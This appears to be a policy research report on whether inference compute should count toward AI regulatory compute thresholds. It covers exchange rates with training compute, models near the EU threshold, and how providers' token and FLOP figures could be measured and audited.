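P is a constant for a given model and task. The exponent b measures how quickly extra attempts help, and it is the smaller of two numbers. The first rises as training reduces the model's errors. The second depends on how many extremely hard questions the task contains, and more training can't change it. Many ordinary questions are very hard for a poorly trained model. As training fixes this, b rises until it reaches the limit set by the task.

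Cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts if b is 0.5, but only ten times as many if b is 1. Each OOM of attempts is therefore worth twice as much to the better-trained model, whose b is 1, and the exchange rate would stay constant only if each OOM of training also became worth twice as much. Levi advises developers to train until b stops rising and then run more attempts.

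Levi tested the prediction on simulated data, on image labels, and on a small language model that learned grade-school mathematics from a larger one. For the language model, he varied the number of worked examples from 10 to 6,309. In all three tests, b rose with the amount of training data and then leveled off. His equations cover only the last layer of a model and assume a perfect checker, so they are better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with Pythia are consistent with this, since extra pretraining helped more when the models made many attempts.

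*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* differs from Levi on one point. In its theoretical model, when a perfect judge chooses among many answers, the error falls with the inverse square of the number of answers, regardless of the amount of training data. But it measures the average squared error of the chosen answer, whereas Levi counts the questions on which every attempt fails.

In both theories, the exchange rate depends on the task. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, extra answers lose their advantage on harder tasks, which raises the rate. This fits Snell and colleagues' results.

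If the judge that picks the final answer is unreliable, generating more answers beyond a certain number makes the result worse, because the judge has more chances to pick a wrong one. The paper reports that results peaked and then declined when Llama 3 8B answered grade-school mathematics problems and a small Mistral model judged the answers. A formula would have to stop counting additional inference at that peak.

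### Agents with millions of tokens

An agent works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, and may need millions of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much larger token budgets help. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the system summarized earlier work when it became too long for the model to read at once.

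The table gives the average gain from raising each test's typical budget to the largest one the researchers used. The last column is the gain divided by the increase in budget, which McFadyen and colleagues do not calculate.

| Test | Typical budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
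| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the budget limit, which was only 37% above the benchmark's typical budget. McFadyen and colleagues nevertheless describe TerminalBench as having little room for improvement beyond the typical budget. The gain per order of magnitude was close to the one on FrontierMath, although such a small increase in budget can't give a precise figure. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, all six models had leveled off by 16,000 tokens.

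The inference slopes in the table differ by a factor of about 100. For the exchange rate to be the same on every test, the gains from training would have to differ just as much. McFadyen and colleagues could not measure those gains directly, but they compared successive generations of models. They estimate that the share of tasks models could reliably solve grew about six times as fast on FrontierMath as on HealthBench. This is only a rough check, because newer generations differ in more than training compute, but a factor of six is far below 100.

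Feedback made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it didn't. Even without feedback, the researchers counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. A user who has no reliable way to choose among the model's answers would therefore get less from the larger budget than the table suggests.

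### Computer attacks

Extra inference consistently helps with hacking tasks. AISI tested seven models on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget, and AISI saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

In this test, using a newer model improved results more than using a larger token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Even if ten times more inference improved GPT-4o's result by 59%, it would average only 2.7 steps.

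Newer models also gained more from extra tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, compared models released in November 2025 with older ones. The newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the price would not deter many attackers.

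AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gains as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. At that pace, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months, so the gain from 1.3 OOM more inference matched roughly a year of progress.

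Extra spending on inference may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, rose with spending, though unevenly. On BOTS v1, a defensive task in which agents investigate attacks by searching computer logs, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its rivals. Extra spending on this task often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the key evidence.

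### Longer tasks need larger reference budgets

AISI also compared the tokens an agent needs with the time a person needs. It used 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and counted only the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

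The reference budget would therefore have to grow with task length, or it would count unavoidable work as extra inference. AISI also gives round numbers of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, but these rise faster than its own fitted relationship allows. If token use scales with task length to the power of 1.0, an hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

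The relationship covers only tasks that at least one agent solved, so it does not mean that agents keep improving with more tokens as people do with more time. Ord points out that human performance on METR's chart rises almost in a straight line with cost; a software engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's and considers this accurate for most tasks today.

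Token counts for agents also depend on how the tokens are counted, because an agent repeatedly rereads its earlier work, often from a stored copy. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave four agent systems 100 million tokens per task, includes tokens reread from storage. Leaving them out would shift a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape, so the choice affects the reference budget but not the slope, as long as a regulator uses the same method throughout.

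### How far one rate can stretch

One exchange rate does not hold across tasks. Extra inference improves performance so little on HealthBench that no useful rate exists, but it brings large gains on FrontierMath and hacking tasks. Separate rates for broad fields would not fully solve this, because even within computer security, attack and defense tasks respond differently to extra inference.

An exchange rate may hold approximately across models that a developer trained in the same way, as Brown and colleagues' parallel curves suggest. It is unsafe to apply that rate to a model that was trained differently after pretraining, even if the developer started from the same pretrained model.

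On some reasoning tests, scores rise steadily over about two orders of magnitude of inference compute, so a constant exchange rate is a reasonable approximation over that range. Ord's example needs the rate to hold over four. The hacking results show that gains can continue at very large inference budgets, but they don't show that each further order of magnitude replaces the same amount of training compute.

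The reference budget clearly goes out of date, possibly within a year. The exchange rate may change too, but that is less certain. The hacking results suggest that inference is becoming more valuable relative to training, but Ruiloba Portilla's four tests show no consistent trend in the inference slope, and he says his data are too sparse to track the rate over time. AISI and METR can't settle the question by testing alone, because the developers of most leading models don't publish their training compute.

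## Which models would a combined formula catch?

With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the product formula would cover a model trained with a third of that compute after a modest increase in inference compute, whatever the exchange rate. A model trained with a hundredth of the threshold would need a 100-fold to 10,000-fold increase, depending on the exchange rate. The choice of reference budget matters as much, and can determine whether the formula covers DeepSeek-R1.

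### How much inference it takes to cross 10^25

A model crosses when its training-equivalent compute reaches the threshold. Solving the product formula for inference gives:

I ÷ I₀ = (10^25 ÷ T)^r

The table shows the result for rates of 1, 1.4 and 2, which cover most of the measured range.

| Training compute, FLOP | Inference needed at r = 1 | At r = 1.4 | At r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 × 10^24 (Qwen2.5-72B) | 1.3 times the reference | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
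| 3.5 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-R1) | 3 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 10^24 | 10 times | 25 times | 100 times |
| 10^23 | 100 times | 630 times | 10,000 times |

Raising the rate from 1 to 2 squares the multiple of the reference inference that a model needs. A multiple of 1.3 changes little, but a multiple of 100 becomes 10,000. If the reference is a 1,000-token answer, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, depending on the rate, which reasoning models write routinely. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP needs 100,000 to 10 million. A long chain of reasoning uses 100,000 tokens, while 10 million is a large budget even for an agent.

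Close to the threshold, an error in the training figure can matter more than an error in the rate. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, even Epoch AI's most confident estimates have a 90% confidence interval of a factor of three in either direction. When developers publish too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers training compute from test scores. It checked this method on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and got 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This was about twice the true figure and put the model above the European threshold when it is actually below it.

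### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to its earlier model V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that the first phase of reinforcement learning added 6 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming that DeepSeek trained on batches as large as in its earlier work. Batches half that size would halve the estimate, while a second phase, about which DeepSeek disclosed less, could double the original estimate. The total is then between 3.6 and 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This report uses Caparelli Piochi's figure of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

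R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 tests, and o1 was ahead on six. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably a little better overall, because developers tend to publish scores that make their own models look good. In February 2025, R1 briefly matched the best American model, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI has not disclosed o1's training compute, but Epoch AI believes it was above 10^25 FLOP, because o1 probably builds on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore cover o1 but not R1.

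Caparelli Piochi presents R1 as a case of extra inference making up for less training. The comparison with o1 doesn't support this, because o1 also writes long chains of reasoning, and Epoch AI thinks R1's may even have been shorter. If o1 took about as much training compute as GPT-4o, DeepSeek matched o1 with roughly a tenth as much, and more efficient training is the likelier explanation. V3 was already well ahead of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute to train. Epoch AI attributes that lead to V3's better architecture and perhaps better data, and the product formula includes neither.

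The formula could still cover R1 because its answers are long. They averaged about 4,000 tokens over the first phase of reinforcement learning and reached about 8,000 by the end of it. The next table gives R1's training-equivalent compute for an 8,000-token answer under four possible reference budgets.

| Reference budget | Inference relative to reference | r = 1 | r = 1.4 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
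| 500 tokens | 16 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 tokens | 8 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 2,000 tokens | 4 times | 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| 8,000 tokens (R1's own usual answer) | 1 time | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |

R1 crosses the threshold at every rate if the reference budget is 500 tokens, but at none if the budget is the length of R1's own usual answer. For budgets in between, the result depends on the rate. At 1,000 tokens and a rate of 2, for example, R1 falls about 1% short of the threshold.

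R1 narrowly misses the threshold if the regulator counts tokens, but crosses it if the regulator counts FLOP. V3's design makes long texts require an unusually large amount of computation. After about 5,000 tokens, relating a new token to the earlier ones takes as much computation as applying the model's parameters to it. If this computation per token grows in proportion to the length of the preceding text, an 8,000-token answer takes about 13 times as many FLOP as a 1,000-token one, and R1's training-equivalent compute at a rate of 2 rises to about 1.3 × 10^25.

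The best reference for R1 is probably the length of V3's answers to the same questions, because V3 is the same model before the reasoning training. Not every developer releases such a counterpart, so this comparison would not work as a general rule.

### A small reasoning model and a popular one

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, the small open model that Zavidnyi and colleagues studied in 2026, has about 4 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount it used for Qwen3, training took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold. The model used an average of 27,000 tokens per mathematics problem when allowed up to 64,000.

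Against a reference of 1,000 tokens, that average gives a training-equivalent compute of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP at a rate of 1, 9.1 × 10^24 at 1.4 and 4.5 × 10^24 at 2. The model exceeds the threshold only at a rate of 1. If the regulator counted the 64,000 tokens available instead of the 27,000 used, the model would also exceed it at a rate of 1.4, with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a law would have to specify which number to use.

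Meta's Llama 3 8B is an example of a small model with many users. Pistillo and Villalobos noted at the end of 2024 that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models. By the usual rule of thumb, Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Because it is not a reasoning model, its ordinary answers would not raise its score above that figure under the product formula, so it would stay far below the threshold.

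A weighted sum with a weight of 1 would put the model over 10^25 FLOP after about 580 billion answers of 1,000 tokens, or 1.6 billion a day for a year. A regulator worried about dependence on a popular model could measure its popularity more directly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests the number of commercial users as a possible threshold for this purpose.

At a rate of 1.4, the product formula puts Llama 3 8B past 10^25 FLOP with 40 attempts at one problem, while the sum hardly changes. But the product can also be badly wrong. Without a cap, it would put the model at 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP with 10,000 attempts, five times California's threshold. Brown and colleagues found that, without a reliable checker, attempts beyond the first 100 hardly improved this model's accuracy on competition mathematics.

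### How many models are just below the threshold

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's database. Fewer than 20 organizations had built a model that large, and fewer than 40 had built one above 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos thought regulators could cope with those numbers.

The database has grown quickly. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP in April 2024 and another 86 that might be. By May 2025 there were at least 324, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025). Epoch AI also identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 and 22 more that it could not rule out.

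The whole database held more than 3,700 models on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Three rough assumptions turn these figures into an estimate for the end of 2026:

- The total above 10^25 rose by 13 in the first half of 2025. At the same pace, it would now be about 70.
- A university course report, *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, lists about 491 large-scale models in an earlier release of the database, when it had 3,237 entries. The same share of 3,700 is about 560.
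- If the number of models falls by the same factor with each order of magnitude, about 200 are above 10^24.

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^24 | Above 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | No count | No count | 81, perhaps 167 |
| End of 2024 | About 20 models | Fewer than 40 organizations | Hundreds of models |
| Mid-2025 | 33 models, perhaps 55 | No count | At least 324 models |
| End of 2026 (estimate) | About 70 models | About 200 models | About 560 models |

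On these estimates, about 130 models are below the European threshold by less than a factor of 10, and about 490 by less than a factor of 100. The second figure is probably too low, because new entries are more likely than old ones to be large.

The number of developers is harder to estimate. The 33 models of mid-2025 came from 12 developers, an average of nearly three each. If that ratio also holds for smaller models, about 50 developers have their largest model within one order of magnitude below the threshold, and about 180 within two. Small companies may release fewer large models than Google does, so these estimates may be too low.

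These totals count training runs. Epoch AI treats V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pretraining run. A combined formula would have to rate them separately, since only R1 writes long chains of reasoning. If every fine-tuned version also needed its own rating, the Llama family alone would add tens of thousands of models.

California's higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP would make the task smaller. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would be above it by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. That would leave about 40 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. One of them is GPT-5. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the model, which would cross 10^26 with only 1.5 to 2.3 times the reference inference. Many of the others probably come from a few large companies,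 since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list.

### False positives and false negatives

Agents would cause the most false positives. Caparelli Piochi points out that a single agent task can involve hundreds of model calls, each with a long chain of reasoning. An agent that uses 10 million tokens uses 10,000 times as many as a 1,000-token reference. At all three rates, that would put any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP over the European threshold, even on a task like HealthBench, where McFadyen and colleagues found that more tokens hardly helped.

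The formula would also rate wordy models too high. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score on FrontierMath with about a ninth of the tokens. If two models with the same training compute differed like this, a formula with a rate of 1.4 would rate the wordier one more than four times higher, despite their equal scores. A developer could then lower a model's rating by teaching it to reason more concisely, even though that improves the model.

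The formula would miss models whose ability comes from something other than compute. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger one. Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that such a student can inherit abilities without using extra inference, so a rule based on inference would not catch it. R1's training included a step of this kind, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 800,000 sample answers, mostly reasoning written by an earlier version of the model. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.1% of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI concludes that a limited amount of such data can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

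Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering any student model whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never releases the teacher. This would catch distilled models better than any adjustment for inference, provided the regulator knows which model was the teacher.

Efficient training causes similar misses. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring training compute from scores, DeepSeek-V2 looked like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, although its developer used only 10^24. At an exchange rate of 1.4, a model would need more than eight times the reference inference to get the same gain. Across all the models tested, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Models with the same training compute can therefore perform quite differently even without extra inference, and a better exchange rate would not correct for that difference.

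### A cap and a floor

A cap on how much inference compute counts toward the threshold would prevent the worst false positives. It would also set a minimum training compute for any model the rule can cover, but that minimum depends on the exchange rate between inference and training compute.

| Most inference that counts | Smallest model covered at r = 1 | At r = 1.4 | At r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
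| 10 times the reference | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 100 times | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 times | 1.0 × 10^22 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

With a cap of 100 times, the rule could cover models trained with as little as 10^23 FLOP or only those trained with at least 10^24, depending on the rate. A developer with a model between the two could not tell whether the law might apply to it. A training-compute floor would remove this uncertainty. If the law exempted every model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, about 130 models would need a rating under the formula instead of nearly 500.

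A floor would also exempt the developers least able to bear the burden of regulation. Rahman and colleagues estimate that training a model with 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which is within reach of many small companies and some universities. But a floor of 10^24 FLOP would not exempt every small developer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that someone trying to evade regulation could train a model with 10^24 FLOP on $1.6 million of hardware, compared with $31 million for 10^25 FLOP.

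The 2023 estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson support a floor of about 10^24 FLOP for tasks whose answers are hard to check, because extra inference on those tasks makes up for at most about a tenfold reduction in training compute.

Where answers are easy to check, as they may be in hacking, the same estimates put the limit at three orders of magnitude, so a model of 10^22 FLOP could in principle reach the threshold. A floor of 10^24 would then exempt small models in a field where extra inference could help them a great deal. Lowering the floor to 10^22 for hacking alone would again cover the hundreds of models that Pistillo and Villalobos doubted regulators could monitor.

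Better training methods will also weaken any fixed floor. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match today's 10^25 FLOP models in about one and a half to four years, without extra inference.

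## Can deployment compute be measured and checked?

Companies that run models for customers already count tokens for billing, so they can measure most of their own deployment compute. Outsiders can only partly check those counts. Regulators get no count when people download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A law would also have to specify which amount of compute to measure, because a hard agent task can use five orders of magnitude more than an ordinary request.

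### Four possible inputs

In this table, the provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it.

| Input | Who knows it | When | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute per task | The provider | After release, from usage records | Compare token logs with customers' bills |
| Largest budget the provider allows | The provider | At release, until the provider changes the setting | Read the published limits and send test requests |
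| Largest budget that still raises scores | Nobody, until someone tests for it | After training, and again whenever methods improve | Repeat the tests |
| Total compute over a year | The provider | After the year ends | Compare token totals with chip or electricity use |

The product formula estimates what a model can do on one task, so it needs the maximum inference compute used on a single task. A few very large tasks may barely change the average. Suppose a service gives a billion 1,000-token answers a day, and one customer also runs 1,000 tasks of 100 million tokens each. The average rises only from 1,000 to 1,100 tokens. At an exchange rate of 1.4, this increase would raise the model's training-equivalent compute by 7%, although each of the customer's tasks uses 100,000 times as much inference as an ordinary answer.

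The maximum inference compute counted should be the provider's limit or the point where more compute stops improving performance, whichever is lower. On HealthBench, for example, models stopped improving by 16,000 tokens, so a provider that allows 10 million should not get a higher rating than one that allows 16,000. Finding the point where improvement stops requires capability tests at several token budgets.

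The weighted sum needs a model's total deployment compute for the year, because that total measures how much people use the model. The maximum compute per request doesn't measure this, since most requests use far less.

### What European providers already document

Developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to documenting a "benchmarked amount of computation used for inference", in FLOP. The Commission's *Model Documentation Form* also requires them to describe the task and hardware behind the figure. The form's examples are 5.1 × 10^17 FLOP and a task of generating 100,000 tokens, which together would mean 5.1 × 10^12 FLOP per token.

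A regulator could use this figure to convert tokens into FLOP, but would still need to know how many tokens a hard task takes. The form also has a field for maximum output size, but that limit applies to each response, not to the total for a task that takes many responses.

Developers choose the benchmark task, and their choice can change the result. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, uses more computation per token as the text gets longer. On the same assumptions as for R1, generating 100,000 tokens in one long answer takes about ten times as many FLOP as splitting them across 100 short answers.

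Industry lobbyists objected to the field while the Code was in draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* warned that people could misinterpret the figures because no standard method existed for tracking and reporting them. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that the field should be removed because the AI Act covers only compute used in development, but the final form kept it. The tenfold difference shows that the complaint about standards was reasonable, though adopting a standard would resolve it just as well as removing the field.

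Two limits make the form less useful for a combined threshold. The Commission's AI Office can see the figure only by requesting it and stating a legal basis and purpose. The documentation duty also exempts most free and open-source models unless they already count as a systemic risk. The developer of a capable open model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may therefore not have to document anything, even though such models are among those a combined threshold is meant to catch.

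### Counting one agent task

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a program. Its main model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, so one token takes about 8 × 10^10 FLOP. The agent makes five separate attempts, each with 100 calls to the model. In each call, the model reads 600 new tokens, such as the output of a test, and writes 400.

The model also needs the text from earlier calls in the same attempt. The provider stores intermediate results in a cache so that the model doesn't have to process this text again. Over the five attempts, the model uses about 25 million cached tokens. Finally, a small model with 8 billion parameters reads all five attempts and picks the best one.

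| Counting rule | FLOP | Multiple of a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| The last call only | 8.0 × 10^13 | 1 |
| All 100 calls in the chosen attempt | 8.0 × 10^15 | 100 |
| All five attempts | 4.0 × 10^16 | 500 |
| All five attempts and the small model | 4.8 × 10^16 | 600 |
| The same, treating cached tokens as new | 2.0 × 10^18 | 25,000 |
| The same, using all 400 billion parameters | 2.0 × 10^19 | 250,000 |

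Of the rules someone might reasonably choose for counting a whole task's compute, the rule for cached tokens changes the result most. At an exchange rate of 1.4, counting them as new raises the model's training-equivalent compute more than 14-fold. Leaving them out is also wrong, because the model must still relate each new token to the cached ones. If the main model were built like DeepSeek-V3, the true figure would be around 4 × 10^17 FLOP, between the two counts.

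The same task can take different amounts of compute from one run to the next. According to Ansari, OpenAI's standard cache lasts 5 to 10 minutes without use and an hour at most, although newer models can keep it longer. If a test run during a software repair outlasts the cache, the model has to process the earlier text again, and the same repair takes far more compute.

The error in the last row is the easiest to correct, by counting only active parameters. It also mostly cancels out in the product formula, which uses a ratio, if the figure for an ordinary answer contains the same error.

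### What a counting standard would have to settle

Erben and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for training compute in their study for the Joint Research Centre, and some carry over to inference. The rules would count only active parameters and weight every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Providers often run finished models at lower precision, so a standard would need a rule on precision.

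Other counting rules would also have to change. Erben and colleagues leave out discarded experiments because these don't alter the final model's parameters. In repeated sampling, however, the compute used for discarded answers should count, because each one was another chance to be right. Erben and colleagues also would not add up the training compute of several models that work together, because they expect such a group to be little more capable than its best member. But whether extra attempts help an agent at all can depend on the model that checks them, so that model's inference should count too.

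A standard for inference would have to settle at least these points:

- where a task begins and ends, including when a user spreads one job over several sessions
- whether to include every attempt and every model, as the reasoning above suggests
- how to count cached tokens, and what to do when a cache expires
- how to include the computation that relates tokens to one another in long texts
- whether to count ordinary software that the agent runs, such as a search engine or a program's tests

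The G7 French Presidency (2026) lists a measurement standard, IEEE P7100, that covers inference as well as training. The standard includes methods for separating AI work from other computing on shared machines. Its purpose is environmental reporting, so it would help more with calculating a yearly total than with deciding which computing belongs to one task.

### Estimating FLOP from chips or from parameters

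Chips do not usually come with a meter that reports total FLOP, so developers estimate it. Erben and colleagues describe two methods for training:

- Hardware: number of chips × peak FLOP per second × training time × share of peak speed achieved
- Parameters: the usual rule of thumb, 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The hardware method covers any training technique, but the developer must know what fraction of peak speed the chips reached, which is typically 20% to 60% for language-model training. The parameter method can be used before training starts and shows how much compute each stage needs, but it relies on details that developers prefer to keep secret. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

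The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. They differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models for which developers had published enough information. When the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the European threshold, Erben and colleagues suggest taking their harmonic mean. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the harmonic mean is 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

They would also use the comparison to catch false reports, but suggest treating a mismatch as evidence of a violation only when it is implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. This test would probably miss a developer who understated training compute by half.

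For inference, the parameter method gives the compute for one task, using a factor of 2 instead of 6. The hardware method can't easily do that, because a chip often serves many customers at once, and Erben and colleagues note that engineers can't measure utilisation separately for programs sharing a chip. But the hardware method can give a total for a whole data centre, so an inspector could use both methods to check the yearly figure.

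A service that uses 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year to give a billion short answers a day would need between about 12,000 and 37,000 A100s at the utilisation rates typical of training, so an inspector who knew only the number of chips could misjudge its compute by a factor of three. Cloud companies could supply better records, but Erben and colleagues point out that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and that some AI developers own or are closely tied to their cloud provider. Inference is also easier than training to spread over many smaller sites, which makes it harder to find by looking for large clusters.

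The product formula only partly dampens errors in inference compute. At an exchange rate of 1.4, a tenfold error changes the result about fivefold, and errors that large are easy to make with cached tokens.

### Forecasts and software settings

Developers can forecast training compute because they have to plan for it. According to Erben and colleagues, the estimate improves as training approaches. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows how many chips it will have. One to three months before, it has a rough model size and amount of data. In the last days or weeks, it commits the chips and settles the final plan. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator at this last stage, when the estimate is reliable but most of the compute is still unused. The AI Act requires notice within two weeks of a developer learning that a model will cross the threshold.

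Nobody can forecast a model's use the way they can forecast its training compute. The yearly total depends on demand, and the average per answer depends on what customers ask. The provider does know the maximum it allows per answer at release, but it can adjust that limit later without changing the model. Suppose a model has a training-equivalent compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the provider allows 64,000 tokens per answer. If the provider raises the limit to 640,000 and the model still benefits from the extra tokens, an exchange rate of 1.4 puts it at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold of 10^25.

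A provider could also release a model with a low limit and raise the limit after the regulator had checked it. The Code of Practice would make this easier to trace, since signatories must update their documentation after relevant changes and keep old versions for ten years, but these records wouldn't give the regulator any warning.

The largest useful budget can rise even if the provider changes nothing. For example, a better checker can raise it for every model used with that checker. Each of those models may then need a new rating.

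### Who controls the budget

Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call. Auditors would check the declaration against detailed logs and a signed specification of the API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests. The proposal would become a technical annex to the Code of Practice and requires no research breakthrough.

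A declaration like this would be easy and inexpensive to test, and it would provide a number at release. But it covers only a single call. The agent in the worked example made 500 calls to its main model. If each call could use 64,000 tokens, the task could use 32 million without any call exceeding the declared limit. The provider could also declare the maximum number of calls and parallel attempts for agents it runs itself, but it can't do that for agents its customers build.

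Providers limit how fast customers can send requests. In May 2026, according to Ansari, Anthropic allowed 50 requests a minute in its lowest paid tier and 4,000 in its fourth. Going by those limits alone, a customer could request 1,000 drafts in 20 minutes in the lowest tier or 15 seconds in the fourth. Token limits could slow this down, but a customer could get around them by using several accounts or providers. Rate limits therefore slow heavy inference on one problem but don't cap the total.

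Developers of open-weight models don't control even the speed. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers disclose a reasoning budget in the model card, the document they publish with a model, but users can ignore that figure and generate as many answers as their chips and time allow. Ansari concludes that there is no shared system for monitoring the private use of such models, and suggests governing the chips instead. A regulator could still estimate only one of the four inputs, the largest budget that improves the model's scores, because testers can download the model too.

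### Checking the provider's figures

Many providers hide a reasoning model's intermediate steps, so customers pay for tokens they can't see. *CoIn* (2025) found that these hidden tokens often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider can inflate a bill by reporting tokens the model never generated or by padding the reasoning with useless text. An agent service could also bill for unnecessary calls.

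*CoIn* proposes a way for customers to check the number of hidden tokens without seeing the hidden text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead trains a model to estimate that number from the question and the answer, and reports low errors in mathematics, programming, medicine and general reasoning. The paper takes this approach partly because cryptographic signatures offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole system that produces them.

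Both methods are meant to catch counts that are too high, but a compute threshold would give providers a reason to report counts that are too low. If a provider that charges by the token underreported, it would have to give the regulator a lower count than it gives its customers, so comparing the two would be a useful check. This check wouldn't work for flat-fee subscriptions or for models that a company uses only internally.

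Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing inference by how close they are to practical use. These are the ones most relevant to measuring it:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Token counts for each request | Currently deployable |
| Separate counts of reasoning and cached tokens | Currently deployable |
| Limits on each customer's requests or tokens | Currently deployable |
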